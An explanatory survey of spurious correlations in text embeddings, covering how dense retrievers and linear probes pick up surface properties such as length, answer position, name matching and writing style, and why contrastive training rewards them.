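# Spurious correlations in text embeddings and the methods that try to remove them

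## What makes a feature of a text embedding spurious or causal?

A text embedding is a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) that a trained model produces for a piece of text. Search systems compare embeddings to find documents that match a query, and classifiers use them to sort texts into categories, such as favourable and unfavourable reviews. Both uses depend on the vector capturing the text's meaning, but it also captures other properties, including the text's length, its wording and its author's style. If one of these properties happens to accompany the right answer in the training data, a system can come to depend on it and then fail on data where the two no longer go together. Researchers call such an association a spurious correlation.

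### From text to vector to ranking

The encoder is the model that produces the vector. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes the design that nearly all current encoders share. A pretrained language model, a neural network that has already learned the patterns of language from a large body of text, turns each word into a vector that depends on the words around it. A pooling step combines these word vectors into one, for example by averaging them. Contrastive training adjusts the network so that matching pairs of texts get similar vectors and non-matching pairs get dissimilar ones. No one assigns meanings to the vector's individual coordinates. In search, there are typically 768 of them, according to *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* (2025), because that is the vector size of BERT, the language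 model in many search systems.

A dense retriever is a search system that uses such an encoder to embed documents in advance and queries as they arrive, then ranks the documents by their similarity to the query. Velev and Spitz (2026), in *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers*, contrast dense retrievers with older keyword methods such as BM25, which add up a separate contribution from each word that the query and the document share. These contributions show why BM25 ranked a document first. A dense retriever's score can't be broken down by word in this way, so a property like length can raise the score without the effect being visible.

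The similarity is usually a dot product or a cosine. For the dot product, one multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. The cosine divides that sum by the norms (the geometric lengths) of both vectors, so that only their directions count:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The absolute level of a cosine means little, and only the order of the cosines matters for ranking. Encoders place their vectors in a narrow cone, as *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) explains, so two unrelated texts can have a large positive cosine.

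Suppose a retriever has to rank two documents for the query "how long do I boil an egg for a hard yolk?" Document A says only "Twelve minutes in boiling water." Document B is a long article about boiled eggs that covers freshness, cracked shells and peeling but never gives a time. Suppose also that the encoder has three coordinates instead of 768 and that each has a plain meaning, which is never true of a real encoder. The first tracks the topic, the second tracks whether the text is about cooking times, and the third tracks length. With made-up numbers, the query is (2, 1, 2), document A is (2, 2, −1) and document B is (2, −1, 2). The query's third coordinate is high because relevant documents in this encoder's training data tended to be long, and contrastive training pulled queries towards them. All three vectors have norm 3, so the cosine with the query is (4 + 2 − 2)/9, or 0.44, for A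 and (4 − 1 + 4)/9, or 0.78, for B. The retriever therefore ranks B first, even though only A answers the query.

A linear probe is a classifier that can use the same vectors. It multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and picks a class from the sign of the total. Training sets only the weights and the constant, and leaves the encoder unchanged. *MMTEB* (2025), a large benchmark for embeddings, tests classification this way. It fits a logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) to the embeddings for at most 100 iterations, and repeats the process ten times. Suppose someone wants a probe that separates documents with a cooking time from documents without one. A probe with a large weight on the second coordinate can do this. If the training documents with times happen to be the long ones, a probe with a large weight on the third coordinate can also separate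 them, and the two probes may have the same training accuracy.

### What an edit changes

One can distinguish the second coordinate from the third by editing the documents and checking whether each edit changes the document's relevance and whether it changes its score.

| Edit | Relevant to the query? | Cosine with the query |
|---|---|---|
| Pad A with filler | yes before, yes after | 0.44 → 0.89 |
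| Cut the time from A | yes before, no after | 0.44 → 0.14 |
| Add the time to B | no before, yes after | 0.78 → 0.96 |
| Shorten B, still without a time | no before, no after | 0.78 → 0.14 |

(Padding turns A into (2, 2, 1) and adding the time turns B into (2, 2, 2). The other two edits both give (2, −1, −1).)

Whether a document answers the query is a causal feature, because changing it changes the correct label. Length is a spurious feature in this example, because it correlated with relevance in the training data but changing it alone doesn't change the label. The imaginary retriever uses length as a shortcut, since its score changes a lot under the two edits that don't affect relevance.

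Adding text to a document often makes it relevant, but only because a longer document has more room for an answer. A test of whether length alone makes a document relevant must therefore add words without adding an answer.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, puts the same idea in the notation of causal inference. P(Y | X₁ = x) is the distribution of the label Y among texts where the feature X₁ happens to have the value x. P(Y | do(X₁ := x), X₂, X₃) is the distribution of Y after someone sets X₁ to x and leaves the rest of the text alone. A feature can predict the label without affecting it, and the reverse is also possible. Eisenstein illustrates this with a toy grammar for restaurant reviews. Suppose, for example, that the grammar makes 80% of pizza reviews positive and 80% of sushi reviews negative. The word "pizza" then predicts the label well, but swapping it for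 "sushi" in a review doesn't change the sentiment.

A less familiar case is a word that affects the correct label without being correlated with it. Suppose negated verbs ("wasn't") are exactly as common as plain ones among positive reviews, and likewise among negative reviews. The word "delicious" then appears equally often in both, because a negation reverses it half the time, so the word alone has no correlation with the label. But replacing it with "disappointing" in any one review flips the sentiment. Eisenstein concludes that no definition of spuriousness means much without domain knowledge. This seems hard to avoid, because someone has to know what the edit would do to the correct label.

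Associations without a causal effect have two common origins, which Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, illustrate with product and film reviews. One is confounding, where a third factor influences both the feature and the label. If people who review books are more upbeat than people who review clothes, and also click "helpful" more readily, then a positive tone will predict helpfulness votes. The other is selection. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many, then genre will predict the score. (Veitch and colleagues' term for a predictor whose output stays the same under edits to what should not matter is "counterfactually invariant".)

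A dataset can contain a spurious correlation that a model trained on it does not use. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) give the example of the word "never" in MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Its odds ratio with the label "contradiction" is 2.86, meaning that the odds of that label are 2.86 times as high when the word is present. The odds ratio does not measure whether a classifier uses the word. To test this, Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model rewrite examples to remove a suspect pattern while keeping the meaning, then measured how much the classifier's predicted probability changed. Of ten patterns that correlated with labels, a BERT classifier depended on nine and a classifier from the related model RoBERTa depended on six. On sentiment data, they used the same procedure and found no pattern that the classifier exploited.

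### Why one dataset cannot settle the matter

Usually nobody can edit the documents and collect new labels, so the causal features have to be identified from a fixed dataset of texts and labels. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that this is impossible in general, no matter how much data there is or how well it is analysed. The paper's example uses abstract yes-or-no features, and is adapted here to search and scaled to 800 query–document pairs. Each document is long or short, gives a direct answer or doesn't, and is relevant or not. A feature "matches" the label when a relevant document has it or an irrelevant document lacks it.

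In one causal story, users want answers. Giving a direct answer decides relevance, with some noise, so that it matches the label in 75% of pairs. Length merely follows relevance, matching it in 80% of pairs in one half of the data and 90% in the other. In a rival story, users want thorough background reading. Length decides relevance, matching it in 85% of pairs, and direct answers merely follow, matching in 80% of one half and 70% of the other. The expected counts are these:

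| What matches the label | All 800 pairs, under either story | Answers causal: half 1, half 2 | Length causal: half 1, half 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both features | 510 | 240, 270 | 272, 238 |
| only the direct answer | 90 | 60, 30 | 48, 42 |
| only length | 170 | 80, 90 | 68, 102 |
| neither | 30 | 20, 10 | 12, 18 |

Both stories produce the same table once each one's pairs are pooled. More data of the same kind would only make the proportions more precise, and no algorithm that sees only the pooled pairs can do better than guess which story is true. Choosing the more predictive feature doesn't help either, because length matches the label in 680 pairs and direct answers in 600, even in the story where length has no effect on relevance.

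The two cases give different counts when the halves are kept separate. If answers are causal, they match the label in 300 of 400 pairs in both halves, while length matches it in 320 pairs in the first half and 360 in the second. If length is causal, it matches the label in 340 pairs in both halves, while answers match it in 320 and then 280. Someone who knows which half each pair came from can therefore look for the feature whose relation to the label is the same in both. Mixing the halves removes this extra information.

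Lin and colleagues' theorem extends this example to a broad class of data. For any such process that mixes several sources, another process yields the same joint distribution of inputs and labels but has different causal features. They also trained models on two sets of coloured digit images, one in which shape determined the label and colour was spurious, and one with the roles reversed. EIIL, which tries to infer the split into sources from the pooled data, reached 67.2% test accuracy when shape was causal and 17.8% when colour was. Its built-in assumption about which feature is spurious suited the first set but not the second. Invariant risk minimization, which receives the true split, reached 66.4% on the first set and 84.7% on the second.

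Knowing the sources of the data does not guarantee that the causal part of the input can be identified, because the spurious relation also has to differ between sources. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) use a simplified statistical model to show that if the relation is the same in every source, the causal part can remain unidentifiable even with unlimited data. They infer that a few diverse datasets can be more useful than many similar ones.

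Some methods work from a single dataset, but they rely on assumptions. In *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, Wang and Jordan (2024) look for features that are sufficient causes of the label, and assume that nothing influences both an item (a text or image) and its label. They justify this by supposing that annotators looked only at the item. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) assume that spurious features tend to lie along the directions in which embeddings vary most. Either assumption may be false for a given dataset.

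### Features that are needed but not sufficient

Padding doesn't affect whether a document answers a question, so a retriever could ignore it without losing anything useful. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) points out that many other features researchers call spurious do bear on the answer. Its main example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the label "neutral"). Negation words in the hypothesis correlate with contradiction, partly because crowdworkers who had to write a contradiction for the datasets often just negated the premise. But negation can also make a hypothesis a contradiction. Slides from AKBC, a conference on building knowledge bases, give an example with the premise "I love dogs". The hypothesis "I don't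 love dogs" contradicts it, and would not without the negation. The hypothesis "I don't love cats" contains the same negation but is neutral.

Joshi and colleagues define the distinction between spurious and causal features using two probabilities from the theory of causation. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label, in an example that has both. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, in an example that has neither. A director's name in a film review has low necessity and low sufficiency, while negation has high necessity and low sufficiency. They define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency, and concede that on a strict reading this makes almost every feature of language spurious, since context can alter the effect of nearly any word.

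The word "not" is a causal feature by the editing test, because removing it changes the correct label, but spurious by Joshi and colleagues' definition, because it doesn't determine the label on its own. These descriptions are compatible if we distinguish the feature from the rule a model applies to it. A model should use negation without assuming that it always means contradiction.

To estimate necessity, Joshi and colleagues masked the feature, had a language model fill the blank with something else, and relabelled the results themselves. They estimated necessity at 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap between premise and hypothesis, and 0 for a pair of exclamation marks they had planted in the data. The estimates rest on only 20 examples, but the difference between 0 and 0.7 is large enough that the small sample hardly matters.

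Removing a feature that a task needs does harm because inputs that require different labels can become indistinguishable. If an embedding loses all trace of negation, the hypotheses "I love dogs" and "I don't love dogs" have the same representation. Given the premise "I love dogs", any classifier must then assign both hypotheses the same label, and one label will be wrong. Joshi and colleagues observed a corresponding loss in a RoBERTa model trained on data in which the feature and the label were independent. They applied iterative null-space projection, which repeatedly finds a direction from which a linear classifier can predict the feature and removes that direction from the representation. After around 300 rounds, word overlap became hard to predict, and accuracy on the inference task fell sharply for the hardest group, pairs with high overlap and no entailment. Removing the exclamation-mark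 feature had no significant effect on accuracy.

A milder remedy is to balance the training data so that the feature no longer predicts the label. This too works differently for the two sorts of feature. Models that Joshi and colleagues trained on balanced data with exclamation marks did about equally well on data without them. Models trained on balanced high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailments, probably because one group requires knowledge of synonyms and the other requires facts about the world. Balancing also made the exclamation marks much harder to extract from the representation (a compression score, higher for features that are easier to extract, fell from 47.6 to 10.2) but left word overlap as easy to extract as before (3.5 against 3.6). Finding a needed feature in an embedding with a probe is therefore no evidence that debiasing failed, since a model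 has to represent "not" somehow to understand "not good".

In search, too, a feature can be necessary without being sufficient. Replacing "egg" with "potato" throughout a document about boiling times makes it irrelevant to a query about boiling eggs, but adding "egg" to an arbitrary document does not make it relevant. A retriever that could not detect shared words would be useless, but one that relies on them too heavily is using a shortcut.

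### Measures and datasets

The usual score for ranking is nDCG@10, the normalised discounted cumulative gain over the top ten results. A document at rank i with relevance grade rel contributes (2^rel − 1) / log₂(i + 1), so the same document counts for less further down. The score is the sum of these contributions divided by the sum for the best possible ordering, so it lies between 0 and 1. In the egg example, A is the only relevant document (grade 1) and ranks second, so the score is 1/log₂ 3, or about 0.63. Padding A moves it to first place and raises the score to 1 without changing the quality of the answer.

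Average accuracy hides a classifier's reliance on spurious features, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy. They group the test examples by label and spurious feature, then take the lowest accuracy of any group. For example, an inference task with three labels and negation as the spurious feature has six groups. In an artificial dataset Holstege and colleagues use, the spurious attribute agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples. A classifier that used only this attribute would be right about 90% of the time on such data, but almost never in the groups where the attribute and label disagree.

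Three datasets recur in this literature. MS MARCO pairs real web search queries with relevant passages from web pages and is the standard training set for dense retrievers. BEIR combines retrieval tests from many domains and tasks, which researchers use to evaluate retrievers on material unlike their training data. Velev and Spitz ran 33 retrievers on its 14 public datasets and scored them by nDCG@10. A retriever that learned a length shortcut from MS MARCO may score poorly on BEIR collections where length and relevance are unrelated, though unfamiliar vocabulary can also lower its score. MultiNLI (MNLI) is a classification dataset of premise–hypothesis pairs with three inference labels. Zhang and colleagues also list it among the training sets for general-purpose embeddings, so its quirks can affect encoders that aren't used for inference.

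Results on test sets built to detect a single shortcut need careful interpretation. HANS, a companion to MultiNLI, contains pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, including pairs where the premise does not entail the hypothesis. Joshi and colleagues found that a large RoBERTa model classified 56.2% of these non-entailment pairs correctly, compared with 93.6% of the high-overlap non-entailment pairs in MultiNLI. The HANS pairs also require understanding grammar that is rare in MultiNLI, such as passive constructions, so some of the gap may have little to do with word overlap.

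## Which surface properties change retrieval scores?

The edits to the egg documents are easy to repeat with real retrievers if you have many pairs of documents that differ in a single property and know which documents are relevant. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) makes such pairs from Re-DocRED, a dataset for relation extraction, the task of finding the facts that a text states about named things. Annotators marked up its Wikipedia passages with triples such as (Albert Einstein, educated at, University of Zurich) and the sentences that support each triple.

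### Building the pairs

Each triple yields a question with a known answer. For example, the relation "educated at" becomes "Where was Albert Einstein educated?", and the answer is the last item in the triple. Fayyaz and colleagues kept only questions for which a single sentence of the passage, the evidence sentence, contains both the subject and the answer. The annotations also show which sentences mention the subject without the answer, and which mention neither. They chose and ordered sentences from these groups to build two versions of a document, then compared the scores that a retriever gave the two versions for the same question. Each test used 250 questions.

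They ran the tests on six dense retrievers from 2021 to 2023: two versions of Contriever, two of Dragon, COCO-DR and RetroMAE.

### One property at a time

**Answer presence.** This test compares two versions of a document that differ only in their opening sentence. For the question "What is the sister city of Leonessa?", one version opens by saying that Leonessa is twinned with the French town of Gonesse, and the other says where in Italy Leonessa is. The two Dragon models were best at scoring the version with the answer higher. The original Contriever, which was trained without relevance labels, tended to score the version without the answer higher.

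The position of relevant information in a document can change its retrieval score. For the query "Which country is Wonyong Sung a citizen of?", all six retrievers scored a document higher when the sentence describing Sung as a South Korean professor came at the start than when it came at the end, after a list of other people named Won-yong. The two versions differed only in sentence order.

**Literal name match.** All six retrievers scored a document higher when it wrote a name exactly as the question did. For the question "When was Seyhun born?", for example, one version of the document calls the architect "Seyhun" and the other calls him "Houshang Seyhoun". When the question used the longest version of a name, documents with that version scored higher than documents with the shortest, so a general preference for short names doesn't explain the result. An exact match can be useful evidence,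 since Gomes and Gomez may be different people, but in these pairs both names referred to the same thing.

**Brevity.** For the query "What series is Lost Verizon part of?", the retrievers scored a single sentence identifying it as an episode of *The Simpsons* higher than a document that also gave the broadcast date and the plot.

This preference can help someone who wants only the answer, because both documents contain it and the short one gives it sooner. *Dense X Retrieval* (2023) divided Wikipedia into passages, sentences or single factual statements, and measured how often the answer appeared within a fixed number of retrieved words. Single statements did best, especially when the limit was 100 to 200 words. The longer document would be better for someone who wants background. The preference becomes an error when a short document without the answer outranks a long one with it. The brevity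 pairs cannot test for this error, because both documents in each pair are relevant.

**Repetition.** For the query "Where was James Paul Maher born?", both documents open with the sentence that gives his birthplace as Brooklyn. The document that repeats the name Maher in its next two sentences scored higher than the one that uses only "he". Those added sentences also state different facts about Maher, so this comparison is less tightly controlled than the one for position. In a separate analysis, Fayyaz and colleagues sorted documents by length and by number of mentions, and found that scores rose with mentions and fell with length.

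### How large are the effects?

Fayyaz and colleagues report these results as paired t-statistics. For each question, one subtracts the score of one version from the score of the other. The t-statistic is the mean of these differences divided by its standard error:

t = mean difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √n)

With 250 questions, chance alone would produce a t value beyond ±1.97 only 5% of the time. In the literal-match test with short names in the question, the six t values range from 13.3 to 17.2, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

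However, t can be large even when the difference is small. If one version's cosine is higher by 0.001 on average over 250 questions, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.001, then t is 15.8. Yet an increase of 0.001 might not move the document past a single competitor. Asking four times as many questions would also roughly double t without any change in the retriever.

Dividing t by √n removes the effect of sample size. Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Masking or Mitigating?*, ran the tests again with 200 pairs per property, replacing the original Contriever with ColBERTv2. They averaged the size of t over the six retrievers. Their overall mean of 8.72 implies the value for literal match in this table, and the last two columns convert t into more readable quantities:

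| Property | Mean t | Mean difference, in standard deviations | Pairs in which the favoured version scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 15.57 | 1.10 | 86% |
| Literal match | about 8.9 | 0.63 | 74% |
| Position | 5.28 | 0.37 | 65% |
| Repetition | 5.17 | 0.37 | 64% |

(The percentages assume that the differences follow a bell curve, and describe a retriever with the average t.)

Brevity therefore has the most consistent effect of the four. We can't tell from these figures how many places a document would move in a real ranking, because that depends on how close the competing documents' scores are.

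A fall in t doesn't always mean that retrievers have become less sensitive to a surface property, because noisier scores also lower t. When Goyal and colleagues had a language model reword each question, the overall mean t fell from 8.72 to 4.02, but documents' scores became more strongly correlated with the position of the answer and with repetition. Goyal and colleagues infer that rewording made the scores noisier and left the retrievers at least as sensitive to these two properties.

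### Surface properties against the answer

Fayyaz and colleagues also compared a short document that lacks the answer with a longer one that contains it. In one example, the question is who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. The short document repeats the game's title and mentions its mixed reviews. The longer one names the publisher, Ubisoft, in a sentence surrounded by unrelated ones about a town in Nigeria.

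Contriever gave the higher score to the document with the answer in 0.4% of the 250 pairs, and Dragon+ did so in 1.2%. Two other models did only slightly better. ColBERTv2, which keeps a separate vector for each token (a word or part of a word) instead of one for the whole document, reached 7.6%, and ReasonIR-8B, a larger retriever from 2025, reached 8.0%. Guessing would have given 50%. Fayyaz and colleagues also gave the documents to the language model GPT-4o, which answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when it had the document with the answer. With the document the retrievers favoured, it did slightly worse than with no document.

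These results show that the other differences between the documents can together outweigh the presence of the answer, but they don't show which difference matters most. The documents differ in length, how often they name the game, where the useful sentence appears, and how much of the text is about the game. The last difference is not purely a surface property, because a document mostly about a Nigerian town is an odd result for a question about a video game, even if it contains the answer.

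The percentages are also a poor guide to ordinary searches, because Fayyaz and colleagues designed the pairs to be difficult. On 7,170 questions from Re-DocRED, Dragon+ searched 105,925 documents and had a recall of 63% in its top ten results. Length may matter outside the designed pairs too, since Fayyaz and colleagues noted a long document as an issue in 33 of the 60 retrieval failures they inspected. But without a similar count for successful searches, we can't tell whether long documents were more common among the failures.

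Doing well on the separate tests doesn't ensure doing well on the combined one. Goyal and colleagues tried HyDE, in which a language model writes a hypothetical answer document and the retriever embeds that instead of the question. HyDE raised COCO-DR's accuracy on the combined test from 2% to 20%, but it also raised the model's mean t on the separate tests from 4.09 to 7.66. Rewording the question lowered the mean t to 2.07 but raised accuracy on the combined test to only 3.6%.

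### How pooling could dilute an answer

Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the preference for short documents comes from compressing a whole text into one vector, so that unrelated sentences "pollute" the representation of the useful one. A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose each sentence has a vector of norm 1, and the document's vector is their average. The evidence sentence has a cosine of 0.8 with the query. The other sentences are unrelated to the query, to the evidence and to one another, so all those cosines are 0. For a document of k sentences, the dot product of the query with the average is 0.8/k, and the norm of the average is 1/√k. The cosine is therefore

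(0.8/k) / (1/√k) = 0.8/√k

Cosine similarity to the query falls from 0.8 for the evidence sentence alone to 0.4 for a four-sentence document and 0.27 for a nine-sentence one. A retriever that uses the dot product without rescaling the average of the sentence embeddings would penalise the longer document even more, giving it a score of only 0.8/9, or about 0.09.

The same arithmetic could explain much of the combined test's result. In that test, the evidence sentence stands between two copies of the same four unrelated sentences. Under the assumptions above, that document's cosine with the query is 0.8/√17, or 0.19. If every sentence of the short document has a cosine of 0.5 with the query, their average has a cosine of at least 0.5. The short document would therefore score higher even if repetition and position had no effect of their own.

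Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, derive a more general formula. Let D be the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between pairs of sentences in a text. The average distance between the text's pooled vector and its sentences is then

1 − √(1 − D(k − 1)/k)

For nine sentences on similar subjects, with D = 0.4, this is 0.20, so the pooled vector stays close to each sentence. For nine unrelated sentences, with D = 1, it is 0.67. According to the formula, the variety of the surrounding text dilutes an answer more than the text's length does.

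In real encoders, each word's vector depends on the rest of the text, and some encoders use the vector of one special token instead of averaging, so a text's embedding is not an average of fixed sentence vectors. Gao and colleagues therefore checked the relationship on BGE-large, a widely used embedding model. They embedded ten sentences joined into one text and compared the result with the embeddings of the separate sentences. The more varied the sentences were, the further the text's embedding was from theirs, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

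They also lengthened texts in three ways: repeating a sentence, adding the sentences that followed it, or adding random sentences from the same collection. On scientific abstracts, adding random sentences until each text had ten drew the embeddings together about three times as much as repeating one sentence ten times. Repetition barely affected searches for the original sentence's nearest neighbour, but adding just one different sentence changed the nearest neighbour in about 30% of cases. Some of these changes are appropriate, since a different sentence changes what a text is about, but the weaker effect of repetition suggests that length alone doesn't explain them.

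### Length also affects similarity between documents

If pooling draws varied texts towards a common centre, the embeddings of long documents should be more similar to one another than those of short ones. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, tested this on 20,000 Reddit comments. They cut each comment to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words and calculated the average cosine between different comments. Between 10 and 150 words, the average rose from 0.904 to 0.968 with DeBERTa, a language model not trained for sentence similarity, and from 0.452 to 0.612 with a version of BGE that was trained for it. With a third model, mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151, with no steady trend.

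Cutting a comment removes content as well as words, so unlike Gao and colleagues' repetitions, this experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of content. Averaging fixed vectors must dilute them, but the mpnet result still suggests that a trained encoder can compensate for much of this dilution.

The effect on DeBERTa was large enough to produce a false finding. An earlier study by Liu had used cosine similarities between DeBERTa embeddings to conclude that conservative Reddit users' comments became more alike after late 2022, relative to the trend and to liberal users' comments. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, which removed any information about politics or date. The replacement comments reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups.

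Greater length can raise or lower a document's similarity to a query. *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (2023) cites earlier evidence that encoders trained with dot products and those trained with cosines have opposite length biases. A retriever that scores long documents higher, like the one in the egg example, is therefore realistic too.

### Position and length in newer models

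Most of the models in these paired tests are several years old. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) measured the effect of answer position on newer ones without altering any documents. It took 92,749 questions from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, and grouped them by where the answer begins in its passage. It also had a language model write questions about the beginning, middle and end of longer web passages. The scores are nDCG@10:

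| Model | SQuAD: answer in first 100 characters | SQuAD: answer after 500 characters | Web: beginning | Web: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.852 | 0.711 | 0.861 | 0.821 |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | 0.851 | 0.778 | 0.875 | 0.818 |
| voyage-3-large | 0.899 | 0.867 | 0.927 | 0.880 |
| NV-embed-v2 | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.874 | 0.881 |
| BM25 | 0.766 | 0.795 | 0.896 | 0.888 |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | 0.935 | 0.945 | 0.952 | 0.947 |

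The first four models are dense retrievers. The last is a reranker, a slower model that reads the query and a document together, and its scores come from a smaller sample of questions. Each column contains different questions, so the questions with late answers could be harder. BM25 and the reranker don't do much worse on late answers, which is evidence against this.

The position effect therefore persists in newer dense retrievers, but its size varies widely. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large loses 0.141 on SQuAD, while NV-embed-v2 loses 0.023 there and nothing on the web passages. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* suggests that NV-embed-v2's more elaborate pooling layer may help. It also describes voyage-3-large as relatively robust. That fits the SQuAD results better than the web results, where voyage-3-large loses slightly more than text-embedding-3-large. The web passages may be the better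 test, because many of these models were probably trained on SQuAD.

The evidence on document length in newer retrievers is less direct. *SAGE* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do research, found that BM25 consistently outperformed dense retrievers such as gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct on documents averaging 13,376 tokens. Dense retrievers had done better than BM25 on an earlier benchmark, where documents were about half as long and the first 512 tokens of a relevant document contained the answer for 86.5% of queries. The two benchmarks also test different dense retrievers, and their agents phrase queries differently, so length and position can explain only part of the reversal.

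### Wording and numbers in newer models

Newer models are still sensitive to exact wording, though less so than keyword search. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) replaced the key items in a set of test documents with synonyms. The score of a Qwen3 embedding model fell by 38.9%, while that of BM25, a keyword search method, fell by more than 89%. Few synonyms are exact, so part of Qwen3's drop may reflect real changes in meaning.

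*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more demanding test. It compares a sentence with a paraphrase that uses different words and with a distractor that uses mostly the same words but means something else. Shared words still caused errors, even in models with additional training to give texts of similar meaning similar embeddings.

A small change in how a number is written can greatly change its value, as in "boil for 12 minutes" and "boil for 112 minutes". *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that in 19 of 24 embedding models, including recent, large ones, the similarity between quantities followed their written form more closely than their numerical value.

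### Writing style

*Writing Style Matters* (2024) had GPT-4o rewrite Wikipedia passages in nine styles, including plain, technical, chatty and emotive ones. Ten retrieval models then ranked the original and its nine rewrites by similarity to a question the passage answers. Most of the newer embedding models gave the original or the plain version the best average rank, while informal and emotive versions ranked lower.

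Length may explain some of these differences in rank. The emotive version and the friendly version with personal anecdotes were longer than the original, and their metaphors and stories are irrelevant to the question. But most of the newer models ranked a version with emojis, abbreviations and slang last among the versions about as long as the original. Losing the question's keywords is an unlikely explanation, because BM25 gave all ten versions similar average ranks.

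*Writing Style Matters* summarises each model's preferences by multiplying the gap between its best and worst average ranks by the standard deviation of all ten. The result is 1.10 for BM25, 1.35 for LLM2Vec-Llama-2-7b and 19.29 for gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct. This score measures how consistently a model orders the versions. Because the versions are ranked only against one another, it doesn't measure how far an informal page would fall in a search that included pages on other subjects.

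The preference also depends on the question's style. When GPT-4o rewrote the questions with emojis and slang, most models ranked the passage in the same style first. Three models favoured the same version whatever the question's style. For gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct it was the original, and for multilingual-e5-large-instruct and SFR-Embedding-2_R it was the plain version. The last two were the only models in the comparison whose fine-tuning data included text written by language models.

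Fine-tuning seems to affect style preference more than the underlying language model does. SFR-Embedding-2_R scored 16.14 on the measure of style preference, while another embedding model also built on Mistral-7B scored far lower. Position preferences can also come from fine-tuning. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) found that models gave the highest similarity scores to evidence in the part of the document that their fine-tuning data had favoured.

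## Why does training on relevance labels reward surface properties?

A retriever can learn from its fine-tuning data to favour evidence in one part of a document, even though the position of an answer doesn't affect whether the document answers the question. This can happen because contrastive training minimises a loss, which the encoder lowers by separating matching documents from non-matching ones. The encoder can use any property that helps to separate them, even if it is unrelated to meaning.

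### The contrastive loss

At each training step, the encoder receives a query q, one matching document (the positive) and several non-matching ones (the negatives). Each document d gets a score s(q, d), usually its cosine with the query divided by a small constant, the temperature. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. InfoNCE, the usual contrastive loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the positive's probability:

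loss = −ln [ exp s(q, d⁺) / Σ exp s(q, dⱼ) ]

Here d⁺ is the positive, and the sum runs over all the documents, including d⁺.

Suppose the positive has a cosine of 0.6 with the query, and two negatives have cosines of 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing these by a temperature of 0.05 gives scores of 12, 10 and 8, so the positive's probability is 0.87 and the loss is 0.14. If all three cosines were equal, the probability would be 1/3 and the loss 1.10. Training changes the encoder's weights to lower the average loss over many such groups of documents.

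### The best possible score

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, derive the score that minimises this loss. One can think of the task as a guessing game, in which someone shuffles the positive in among the negatives and the retriever has to give the probability that each document is the positive. Let p_pos(d | q) be the probability of drawing document d as a positive for the query, and p_neg(d | q) the probability of drawing it as a negative. If the draws are independent, Bayes' rule makes the correct probability for document i proportional to

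p_pos(dᵢ | q) × (the product of p_neg(dⱼ | q) over all the other documents)

Dividing this by the product of p_neg over all the documents, which is the same for every i, leaves p_pos(dᵢ | q) / p_neg(dᵢ | q). The correct probabilities are therefore proportional to this ratio.

The expected loss equals a fixed amount, which no retriever can avoid, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the correct probabilities and the softmax's. This divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. The best scores are therefore those whose exponentials are proportional to the ratio:

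s*(q, d) = ln [ p_pos(d | q) / p_neg(d | q) ] + C(q)

The constant C(q) is the same for all documents, so it doesn't affect their ranking. A document's best score depends only on how much more common it is among the query's positives than among its negatives.

Now describe each document by its meaning m and its surface properties a. The probability of a document is the probability of its meaning times the probability of its surface properties given that meaning, so the logarithm splits in two:

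s*(q, d) = ln [ p_pos(m | q) / p_neg(m | q) ] + ln [ p_pos(a | q, m) / p_neg(a | q, m) ] + C(q)

The term containing *a* compares positives and negatives with the same meaning. It is zero only if the surface properties have the same distribution in both groups. Otherwise, as Huang and colleagues point out, a scorer that uses meaning alone can't in general reach the lowest possible loss.

This example uses made-up numbers, not figures from Huang and colleagues, to show the rough size of this term. Suppose that among documents with a given meaning, 60% of positives are short but only 30% of negatives are. Being short then adds ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.69 to a document's best score, and not being short adds ln(0.4/0.7) = −0.56, a gap of 1.25. A long document therefore outranks a short one only if its meaning is more than e^1.25 = 3.5 times as strong a sign of relevance. At a temperature of 0.05, the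 gap corresponds to about 0.06 of cosine similarity. A different temperature would change the cosines but not the order of the documents.

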